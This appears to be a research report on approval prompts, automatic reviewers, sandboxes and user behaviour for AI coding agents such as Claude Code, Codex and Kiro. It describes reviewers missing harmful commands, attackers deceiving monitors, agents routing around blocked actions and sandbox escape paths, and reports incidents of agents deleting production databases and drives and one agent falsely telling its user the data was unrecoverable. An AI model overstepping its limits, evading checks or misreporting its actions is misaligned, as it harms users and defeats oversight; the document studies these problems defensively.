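The two figures for ambiguous requests differ because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer doesn't check. This gap was worst in clean-up tasks, where the overall miss rate reached 92.9%. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded a system's state. In real work, much of that state is stored on a remote server instead of in the project folder, so the test may exaggerate how often agents can do this.

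The result for the 160 reviewed actions is more worrying, because the reviewer blocked about 30% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation and 31.9% of the acceptable ones. A block was therefore almost no help in telling whether the user had authorised the action.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload. Their paper appeared only 11 days after auto mode's release, and Anthropic has since changed both the policy and the information that the reviewer receives. The current version may do better, but the published results of the Apollo and Trajectory Labs tests don't show whether it does, because neither test focused on ambiguous requests from honest users.

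### Commands with hidden effects

A reviewer can also fail when the request is clear. In one test by Wu and colleagues, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the request exactly. But the project's code also deleted three database tables, which neither the user's message nor the tool call mentioned.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode through Anthropic's official software, but with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. The experiment therefore tests the design of auto mode more than the product customers get. Across 682 tasks in which a careless solution would cause harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. This small improvement is uncertain because the runs without approval used different agent software.

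In another 102 tasks, the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run. Of these tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6% without approval.

Their alternative, called Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container with no network connection. It records which files the command changed, whether it read passwords, and what it tried to contact, then gives a short report to the reviewing model. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason. In the migration example, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part of the migration.

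When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, harm in the hidden-behaviour tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Each of these tasks had a harmless twin with an identical request and command. Caper blocked 2.0% of the twins and auto mode 3.9%, so Caper reduced harm without blocking more of the harmless tasks.

When the reviewing model predicted a command's effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Reliable review required observing what the command actually did. Caper still can't undo anything that happens outside the container, and a hostile program could run harmlessly during the trial and cause harm later.

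Wu and colleagues left Codex out of the comparison because most of the harm in their tasks comes from actions inside the workspace, which would never reach Auto-review in Codex's default sandbox.

### Are people indispensable?

Wang and colleagues argue that no automatic reviewer can replace human participation. Such a reviewer has to infer what the user wants from the request, and requests are often vague. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head. An attack that deceives the agent may also deceive a reviewer built on a similar model. They expect the last two problems to persist as AI improves, because a more capable model still lacks information that nobody has given it, and using one model to guard another remains circular.

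*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 2,208 versions of requests for software operations work, with approval turned off. The correct action stayed the same while the wording became less precise, for example by changing a branch's full name to "the old one". In the runs where the agent acted, it affected the wrong thing or went too far 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or production system hardly made the agents more cautious.

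This study shows how often a reviewer would have to catch a bad guess, though it didn't include a reviewer. The person who wrote "the old one" knows which branch they meant, but asking them to approve the deletion only helps if they read the branch name in the prompt and notice that it is wrong. Anthropic's testers missed most of the obviously dangerous commands, and a wrong branch name is easier to overlook.

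Asking the user a question before the work starts may make better use of their knowledge. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting agents ask for clarification improved the agents' success on programming tasks by up to 74%. This supports a different kind of human participation from the kind most approval prompts provide.

The argument about missing context combines two problems: missing facts about the workspace and missing information about what the user wants. Caper shows that software can supply facts about the workspace, such as whether a command deletes a table, which a person looking at `make migrate` wouldn't know either. But it can't determine whether the user minds losing the table. A reviewer can handle this safely by blocking whenever consent is unclear, but it will then stop some work the user wanted. If it allows those actions instead, it may miss harm. A person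 is needed only if the work has to continue after a block.

The attacks on auto mode and Auto-review confirm Wang and colleagues' point that attackers can deceive reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review offers no real protection against a model that hides its aims, because the model could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox.

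But a reviewer that attackers sometimes defeat can still stop many attacks, and most people in Li and colleagues' experiment also failed to notice a compromised agent. The circularity is also weaker if the agent and the reviewer receive different information. Auto mode's reviewer doesn't receive the web page that misled the agent, so an attacker has to get past it some other way.

Wang and colleagues also used industry practice to support their argument, but they have lost that support now that auto mode is Claude Code's default. The change doesn't prove them wrong, because companies also have commercial reasons to interrupt users less.

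Their strongest remaining point is that a direct rule is more reliable than a guess about intent, because software can check a rule such as "only read files in `/project`" without interpreting anything. Claude Code still applies deny and ask rules before the reviewer, so users can set firm limits without approving each action. But people have to know in advance what to forbid, and in Yan's experiment most chose "ask" instead of "never".

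Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Someone who checks a few important changes should be more attentive than a tester facing a fiftieth routine prompt, but will need to see the command's likely consequences as well as its text.

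## What do sandboxes prevent, and would they have stopped known accidents?

A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, even if a person or an automatic reviewer approved it by mistake. It is good at keeping an agent away from the rest of the computer and from unfamiliar internet addresses. It helps much less when the agent damages something it needs access to for its task. Of five reported accidents from 2025 and 2026, an ordinary sandbox would probably have stopped one. The remedy for most of the others is to give agents narrower access to databases and accounts.

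### How the operating system confines a command

A command that an agent runs is an ordinary program, so it has to go through the operating system to open a file or connect to a network. A sandbox makes the operating system block some of those actions.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. According to OpenAI, Codex starts each command with a profile that matches the user's sandbox mode. If the profile allows writing only in the workspace, a command that tries to change a file elsewhere gets an error.

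On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, a program that restricts what a command can access on the computer. In Claude Code's version, most files outside the workspace are read-only, and commands can't connect directly to the outside network. Codex adds seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks chosen kinds of requests to the operating system. Codex also has a sandbox for Windows, but Claude Code doesn't, so its commands run unconfined there unless the user works inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux layer for Windows.

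These limits also cover every program the command starts, so a script can't delete a file outside the permitted folders, even if a deny rule on `rm` misses the deletion.

Once a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list of allowed addresses, which starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about a new address. In auto mode, the model names the addresses a command needs, the automatic reviewer judges them together with the command, and any approval lasts only while that command runs. Codex gives commands no network access by default.

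### Why file and network limits need each other

Suppose hostile code in a project's tests tries to steal a login key from the user's home folder and change a file that the terminal runs every time it opens. The table shows what would happen under the two normal limits of Claude Code's sandbox, and with one of them missing.

| What the hostile code tries | Both limits | File limits only | Network limits only |
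|---|---|---|---|
| Read the login key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Send the key to an unfamiliar address | Blocked unless someone approves the address | Succeeds | Blocked unless someone approves the address |
| Change the terminal's start-up file | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |

The key is sent out immediately if the sandbox doesn't limit network access. If it limits network access but not file access, the harm comes later, when the altered start-up file runs outside the sandbox with unrestricted network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives much the same reason for using both limits.

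By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to protect. Unless users block these reads themselves, only the network limit stops a command from sending credentials off the machine.

In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and Claude sent cloud login details to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The instructions came from the user, so a model that follows its user was unlikely to refuse them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

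Inside the workspace, the sandbox also blocks writes to a few files that could cause code to run later, such as Claude Code's settings and the scripts that git runs automatically. Users can't exempt these files individually.

However, Claude Code has several ways to run commands outside its sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request a retry outside it. In Manual mode the user is asked to approve the retry, in auto mode the reviewer decides, and in bypass mode the command runs without approval. A matching allow rule also approves the retry, so someone who chose "don't ask again" for a command months ago may also have allowed it to run outside the sandbox.

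Bypass mode also opens the network, so commands can contact any address that nobody has specifically blocked, unless the user or an administrator has set a strict list. With the standard settings, the sandbox only weakly makes up for bypass mode, though someone who turns on both may expect more protection. Codex's "never ask" setting does not give commands this way out of a workspace sandbox.

Claude Code also runs commands unconfined if the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing. A separate setting makes it exit instead. Sandboxes are a strong boundary, but researchers sometimes find flaws in them and in the software around them.

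### Local sandboxes and disposable machines

An agent in a local sandbox works on the user's real files and can delete them, while an agent on a cloud machine works on a copy. The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, and its last column is inferred from what each design exposes.

| Where Claude Code runs | What the boundary encloses | What a mistaken mass deletion could destroy |
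|---|---|---|
| On the user's computer, with the built-in sandbox | Shell commands | Most of the real workspace |
| In a container with the project folder attached | The whole agent | The real project folder |
| In a virtual machine with the project folder attached | The whole agent, with its own operating system | The real project folder |
| In a cloud session | The whole agent, on Anthropic's servers | The copy in the cloud |

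The `exports` folder from the earlier comparison would survive an ordinary cloud session. The user never committed it, so the copy from GitHub wouldn't contain it, and the agent couldn't delete the original on the user's laptop. A container or virtual machine wouldn't protect the folder if the user attached the original with write permission.

A sandbox can let an agent write files without letting it delete them. In May 2026, Anthropic described three ways of attaching a folder in Cowork's virtual machine: read-only, full access, and writing without deletion. The third would also have saved `exports`, although an agent could still overwrite a good file with a bad one.

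A cloud machine can also keep the user's credentials away from the agent. In a Claude Code cloud session, the user's GitHub token stays outside the machine, so hostile code in the session can't steal it. The agent uses a limited credential instead, and a proxy outside the machine checks each git request, including whether a push goes to the permitted branch, before adding the real token.

Isolation makes it harder for companies to oversee agents, because security software on an employee's computer can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

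### Damage inside the boundary

Sandboxing does little to stop a coding agent from breaking the code it is asked to fix, because the agent must be able to change that code. Anthropic warns that any set-up with a writable project folder lets the agent modify the project, and that any set-up with network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

The same problem arises when a user gives an agent access to an account. Suppose an agent needs to query a customer database, and the user allows connections to its address and supplies a password. The sandbox can't distinguish a query that counts customers from one that deletes them, because both go to the same permitted address. The database has to block the deletion, for example by giving the agent a read-only login.

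Anthropic came to a similar view of its lists of allowed network addresses. It now treats each entry as permission to use any function of the service at that address, whereas it previously treated the entry as a destination. Allowing a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a package may also let the agent upload private files.

### What sandboxing saves and costs

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The company didn't say how many employees the figure covered or how it made the comparison.

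That figure measures interruptions, not accidents prevented. It also predates auto mode, so a user who turns on the sandbox today would avoid far fewer prompts. The sandbox's main benefit now is that it limits the damage when the reviewer is wrong.

The cost side has better evidence. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 models, each with its own agent software, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs such as compiling programs and configuring servers. Each model tried each task three times under three policies:

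- **No restrictions.** The agent had administrator rights, open network access and a writable disk.
- **No administrator rights.** The network and disk stayed open.
- **Strict policy.** The agent could contact about 205 approved developer domains and write only in a small set of folders, and it had no way to regain administrator rights.

Every model succeeded less often and cost more under the strict policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose only 21.4%.

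Some of that loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something the strict policy forbade. The next table leaves those out.

| Outcome on the other 82 tasks | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

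Most of the drop came from removing administrator rights, which an agent on a laptop usually lacks anyway. The 1.8-point drop from the second policy to the third is therefore probably the better guide to how much a sandbox hinders everyday work. The comparison is rough, since the strict policy changed several things at once and a laptop already has more software installed than a test container.

Agents rarely gave up when an action was blocked. Under the strict policy, about a third of the runs with complete records included at least one blocked action, and runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals. Davidovich and colleagues also used one model to run two tasks 100 times each with and without the restrictions. The restrictions roughly tripled the typical cost of both tasks, almost entirely because the agent worked around them, for example by compiling tools it couldn't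 download.

The restrictions mainly affected tasks whose standard solution no longer worked. On 32 such tasks, the success rate dropped from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost rose to 2.59 times its original level. The success rate barely changed on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked. A company could therefore find out where agents are likely to struggle by first running its usual build and test scripts inside a proposed sandbox.

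These agents also worked under harsher conditions than most users would impose. They didn't know about the restrictions in advance, and nobody could grant an exception. Claude Code tells the model which address it blocked, and Codex can ask the user for access. Their success rates should therefore fall less than in the experiment, but users will have to answer some prompts. The experiment didn't measure how much harm the restrictions prevented.

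### Vague requests inside a container

For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues ran their UnderSpecBench tests inside containers with restricted networks. The containers protected the researchers' computers but couldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong branch, because the right and wrong branches were in the same container.

The benchmark has 69 tasks based on documented incidents, software flaws and the behaviour of real tools. Each task comes in 32 versions that differ in how clearly the request states the action, how precisely it names the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. A program compares the state before and after each run, then checks the differences against a list of what the agent should and shouldn't have changed.

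Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The 55.8% to 67.8% range given earlier is higher because it excludes runs in which the agent took no action.

Naming the target precisely made the largest difference. When the request gave a full, unique name, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe and correct. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one", 8.6% were, and the agent acted on a wrong target in 75.1%. Agents were about as likely to act when the harm would have spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%).

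Agents went too far in 59.8% of runs that involved deploying software or directing traffic, compared with 14.4% of runs that involved tickets and similar project records. A deployment tool often controls many services, so a small edit can affect all of them. Restricting the agent to one folder wouldn't separate the service the user meant to change from the others.

The software around the model also affected how often it asked questions. The same OpenAI model asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier. A default that encourages questions could prevent mistakes that a sandbox can't. However, the models in these tests were small or relatively old, and current ones may guess less.

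### Five accidents and the settings behind them

| Accident | Setting in force | Had the user changed it? | Was anyone asked? | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | One database for testing and live data, which the agent could change | No | No | Separate databases |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A check that the previous step had worked |
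| Google Antigravity, late 2025 | Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking | Apparently | No | A sandbox limited to the project folder |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Access limited to the test system |
| OpenClaw mailbox, 2026 | A typed instruction to confirm first | Unclear | No | Approval enforced by software, or read-only access |

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs the code. On the ninth day, the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

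Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr, but no setting enforced them. Replit had no planning-only mode at the time. It also used a single database for testing and for the live app, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to this overly broad access.

A sandbox on Lemkin's computer would have made no difference, because the agent ran on Replit's servers with access to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced within days that the company was automatically separating the development and live databases, as The Stack reported. By November 2026 the agent could read a copy of the live database but not change it, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*.

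Changes the agent makes to the structure of the test database can still reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. Asking for approval at this point is better than asking before every command, because publishing is less frequent and the user can see the consequence in the prompt.

Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. An agent's description of an accident isn't reliable evidence about what can be undone or why the accident happened.

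**Gemini CLI.** In the same month, Google's terminal agent misread a failed attempt to create a folder and then deleted files belonging to a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Gemini CLI normally asks before each command. If Gupta had kept that default, he would have had to approve the harmful step, but it could have looked sensible to anyone who thought the folder existed. A sandbox would have helped only if the files were outside the area the agent could change.

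The agent in Antigravity, Google's coding editor, deleted a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. The user, a Greek photographer identified as Tassos M, was building a tool for sorting photographs. He was running the agent in Turbo mode, which lets it execute commands without approval, and he accepted part of the blame, according to a news report kept by the database. He couldn't recover the files but had copies of most of them on another drive.

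The drive deletion is the clearest case for a sandbox. The task concerned one project, so blocking writes outside that project's folder would have protected nearly all of the drive without interrupting the user. A mandatory prompt before deleting a whole drive, like the one Claude Code keeps for critical folders even in bypass mode, might also have prevented the loss. Claude Code's own sandbox wouldn't have been available on his Windows machine.

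**PocketOS.** In 2026 an agent in the Cursor editor was working on a task for a test system when it deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups. This disrupted the work of the car-rental businesses that use PocketOS's software, as Ji and colleagues recount. Audience Intelligence's *Clear the cache*, a weaker source that gives the wrong year, adds that the agent made the deletion using an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task.

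If that account is right, three limits might have helped. A block on reading credential files would have hidden the token, and a network limit could have stopped the command from reaching the hosting company. A token that worked only on the test system would have been the most dependable limit. In April 2026, Cursor's default was to ask before running commands, so someone may have approved the deletion or turned the prompts off, but it isn't clear which. Backups held under a separate account would have made recovery easier.

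In the OpenClaw mailbox deletion that Willison described, the only known safeguard was the user's typed instruction. A sandbox around the computer's files wouldn't have protected the inbox either, because an assistant that manages email needs access to the mail service. The effective default would have been software that blocks deletions until they are approved, or a connection that lets the agent read and label messages but not delete them.

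### Why accident reports can't give rates

Public reports give at best the number of accidents, and never the number of sessions, so they can't be used to compare how often products cause accidents. For example, if one product had three reported deletions in three million sessions and another had one in 100,000, the first would have more reports, but the second would have ten times as many per session.

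Public accounts of accidents don't provide a reliable count either. People are more likely to post about a lost drive than a lost file, and journalists are more likely to notice an accident that happens to a well-known founder. An accident that an approval prompt or a sandbox prevented usually goes unreported. Coverage can also make one accident look like several. Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* and TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* both describe what happened to Tassos M, and a wrong date like the one for PocketOS could cause a single deletion to be counted twice.

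Other reports each come from one person and are unconfirmed. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user wrote that Antigravity had wiped the main drive of a Windows laptop on 21 July 2026. The incident resembles the earlier accident, but two similar reports don't show that Antigravity is getting worse or that it is more dangerous than a rival with no such reports.

Comparisons between settings have the same problem. The Antigravity deletion happened in Turbo mode, which removed a chance to stop it. But we can't tell from this how much riskier Turbo is without knowing how many people use it and what they use it for. Makers would have to publish how many sessions ran under each setting and how many of those caused damage. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions came closest, but it left out those totals.

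## What do approval prompts cost users, and how do users respond?

Frequent approval prompts take up users' time and attention, and many users respond by switching them off. In mid-2026, Claude Code still required approval by default for every file edit and most commands, but a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The settings users choose can therefore matter as much as the maker's default.

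### How often agents interrupt

Giri and Raina reported that Kiro prompted users on 15.8% of tool calls, or 158 per 1,000. Amazon staff later tried automatic review for two weeks. In a one-week sample, permission rules decided about 70% of their agents' actions, and a model reviewed the other 30%. The model referred about 2% of the actions it reviewed to the user, or about 6 prompts per 1,000 total actions.

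Automatic review probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 158 to 6, because the two groups may have done different work and written different rules. The lower figure also leaves out prompts from rules that make Kiro always ask. The higher figure may include sessions in which the user had trusted every tool and so got no prompts. If it does, users who kept the default averaged more than 158 interruptions per 1,000 calls.

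Codex needs fewer approvals to begin with. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, 72 per 1,000 needed approval. With the automatic reviewer on, the agent stopped to ask a person only 0.3 times per 1,000 actions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to about ten actions. At Kiro's rate, those 40 actions would produce roughly six prompts. Some instructions led to more than 100 actions, which would mean 16 or more prompts from a single instruction.

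The agent stands idle until someone answers its prompts, so the user can't leave it to work. This is a bigger problem than the time spent answering, which is short for six prompts. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". An Amazon employee who asked Kiro to set up a workspace got 15 approval requests for basic steps such as listing files, but none for the same job with automatic review.

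People who know their subject well probably get more prompts per instruction, because the agent takes more actions for them. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise at the task and found that expert sessions averaged about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five in novice sessions. The users best able to judge these requests may therefore have the most reason to tire of them.

### How a strict default becomes loose in practice

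| Product and date | What users did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, June 2026 | Wrote an allow rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% of active terminal users |
| Claude Code, mid-2026 | Used bypass mode or chose "don't ask again" for a command | 62% of users |
| Claude Code, mid-2026 | Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Kiro, one week in 2026 | Started with every tool trusted | 13.4% of interactive terminal sessions |

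The last two rows count sessions, not people. A small group of heavy users could account for many of those sessions, so the share of people who regularly use bypass mode may be well below 25%.

The allow rules are broader than the first row suggests. About 97% of the users who had written a command rule had one that permitted almost anything, because it allowed any shell command (5%) or a whole language interpreter (43%). The 97% figure assumes that Anthropic counted the 5% and 43% as shares of all active terminal users.

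A Claude Code user in Manual mode who tires of approving a Python test script can allow every command that starts with `python`. The agent can then use Python to change, delete or upload files without asking. Claude Code still shows the session as Manual and still asks before ordinary edits, so the user has little reason to notice how much the agent can now do without approval. Anthropic wrote in its March account of auto mode that many users set up such rules for convenience.

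Users have an obvious incentive to set permanent approval rules, because each prompt takes a little attention and a single rule removes every later prompt of that kind. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" when the user is most likely to be annoyed, and the user gets no later reminder to revoke it. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in production show only the raw command on one line, so people often make a lasting decision with very little information.

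A stricter default can stop fewer harmful actions than a looser one if users bypass it more often. Suppose one product's prompts would stop 60% of harmful actions when active, but 40% of sessions run in bypass mode. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, the product stops 36% of them. A rival's looser prompts would stop 50% when active, but only 5% of sessions bypass them, so the rival stops 47.5%.

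How often this happens depends on why people use bypass mode. Some would choose it under any default, and some run it inside a container, as Anthropic recommends. The published shares don't separate these people from those who were tired of prompts. Giri and Raina write that many Kiro users trusted all tools after enough prompts, and Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypass mode. Both companies were promoting automatic review when they wrote this, but their explanation is plausible.

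The Claude Code figures are also from before auto mode became the default. At the time, Anthropic said the share of users with these rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A new user now gets few prompts, so has less reason to write a broad rule.

Other users try to control the agent with written instructions instead of settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists a complaint from someone who had given Claude Code more than 30 pages of rules and a custom procedure that required it to ask permission first. The agent repeatedly edited infrastructure files anyway. This is one user's report, but it fits the earlier evidence that instructions to a model are weaker than rules that software enforces.

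### What developers say they do with prompts

Researchers asked developers about their habits in two 2026 studies. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August. They then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September.

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose several answers, and many looked only at part of a request, such as the file name. Yet elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Respondents may have a loose standard for close attention, so the survey probably overstates how carefully they review requests.

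Most respondents took more care checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and unexpected requests (63.6%), but a third said they had become less careful over time. Deadlines also made people less careful, and one interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything."

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and changing production settings, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

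Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none, though the latter group had only 46 people. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

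Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changes to a file line by line, were less likely to approve without careful review destructive commands, access to secrets and two other types of sensitive action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people are more likely to read diffs.

Approving a request without close review isn't always a mistake, since many requests are familiar and harmless. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about allow rules, so they can't tell how many prompts each person still received. 79% of their respondents used Claude Code, whose default changed for many subscribers on 14 August, so some may have been describing Manual mode and others a setup that rarely showed them approval prompts.

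In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. Even a separate default for each activity would therefore be too strict for some developers and too loose for others.

### What people would never allow

Salerno and colleagues asked which requests people would never grant to an agent.

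| Request | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Administrator rights | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

Respondents were more divided over deletion than over the other three. Most were less willing to allow it but didn't rule it out, perhaps because they can often restore a file. One interviewee relied on backups and git to restore files, and preferred to carry out any justified deletion personally.

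These limits don't fit well with the usual defaults for reading files. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and most coding agents read project files without asking. But a project can contain passwords or customer records, and read access alone is enough for an agent to expose them to a model or a hostile website. OpenCode 2 asks before reading `.env` files, which is closer to what these respondents want, even though its other defaults are very permissive.

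Users can also accept a permission but object to how the agent uses it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach (e.g. "don't do anything that needs my password") as well as a single action (e.g. "don't open this password file").

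### What would make people grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked this as an open question and sorted 175 answers. Most (66%) wanted agents to be more reliable. Fewer wanted to see what the agent does and why (35%), to have firm limits on it (34%), or to be able to undo its mistakes (19%), but 59% mentioned at least one of these three.

When Salerno and colleagues offered people a list of options, more than 80% said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment or when the access was clearly bounded. Only about a third of people bring up such limits unprompted.

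Many respondents also wanted a lasting record of the agent's actions (57.9%) and finer control over what it could access (56.1%). But a record might not get much use. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study logged or audited agent actions, and 42.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning or read only part of it because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. A short list of deletions, outside connections and other unusual actions would probably help more than a complete log.

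Without approval prompts, users would still have to supervise agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more tiring were also somewhat more likely to report accepting code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.22) and doesn't establish which caused which.

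### Does auto mode make people more productive?

When Anthropic announced the new default in August, it said that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed code changes). It didn't say how many people it compared, over what period, or whether it adjusted for differences between them.

As in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, users chose auto mode themselves, and this alone could produce a 25% gap in pull requests. For example, 100 experienced developers might each submit 11 pull requests a month and 100 less experienced developers 7 each, whether or not they use auto mode. If 75 of the experienced developers and 25 of the others chose auto mode, its users would average 10 pull requests a month and non-users would average 8.

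| | Experienced | Less experienced | Pull requests per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose auto mode | 75 | 25 | 10 |
| Stayed in Manual | 25 | 75 | 8 |

The auto mode group submits 25% more, although nobody became faster. The real groups probably differed in a similar way. Anthropic's usage research shows that experienced users auto-approve actions more often. In its expertise study, 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or above ended in verified success, compared with 15% of novice sessions.

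People also choose a mode to suit the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. These tasks have a measurable goal, so the agent can check its progress. If people save auto mode for work like this, they could submit more pull requests because the work suits agents. Their choice of tasks could also bias the count downward if they save auto mode for long tasks that produce few pull requests.

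The same users review actions themselves for other work. Zhou approves actions by hand when Claude reviews colleagues' code for him. An engineer at Gusto checks each command when a session involves production systems. Evan Magnussen, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting the feature, but even they don't want automatic approval when an action reaches another person or a live system. In Claude's own apps, the automatic reviewer can approve such messages by default.

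Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, across all Claude Code usage. This is partly by design, because removing most prompts lengthens the gaps between them. The figure supports the claim that auto mode lets people leave an agent alone, but it doesn't measure how much useful work the agent does in that time. Longer gaps also give a mistaken agent more time to continue before anyone checks.

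More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished work, because someone has to review them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code. Auto mode may therefore save its user time partly by giving a colleague more to review.

Anthropic could produce better evidence from its own rollout, which made auto mode the default for Team users about six weeks before Enterprise users. Comparing how each group's output changed over those weeks would remove much of the self-selection. The comparison would be more useful if Anthropic also counted how many pull requests the companies accepted and later had to fix.

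### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users can turn off approvals and still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users' habits changed as they gained experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual was the default.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action ran without approval | About 20%, with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
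| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in strategy, with people moving from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, emphasising that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does after one instruction), but even experienced users let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

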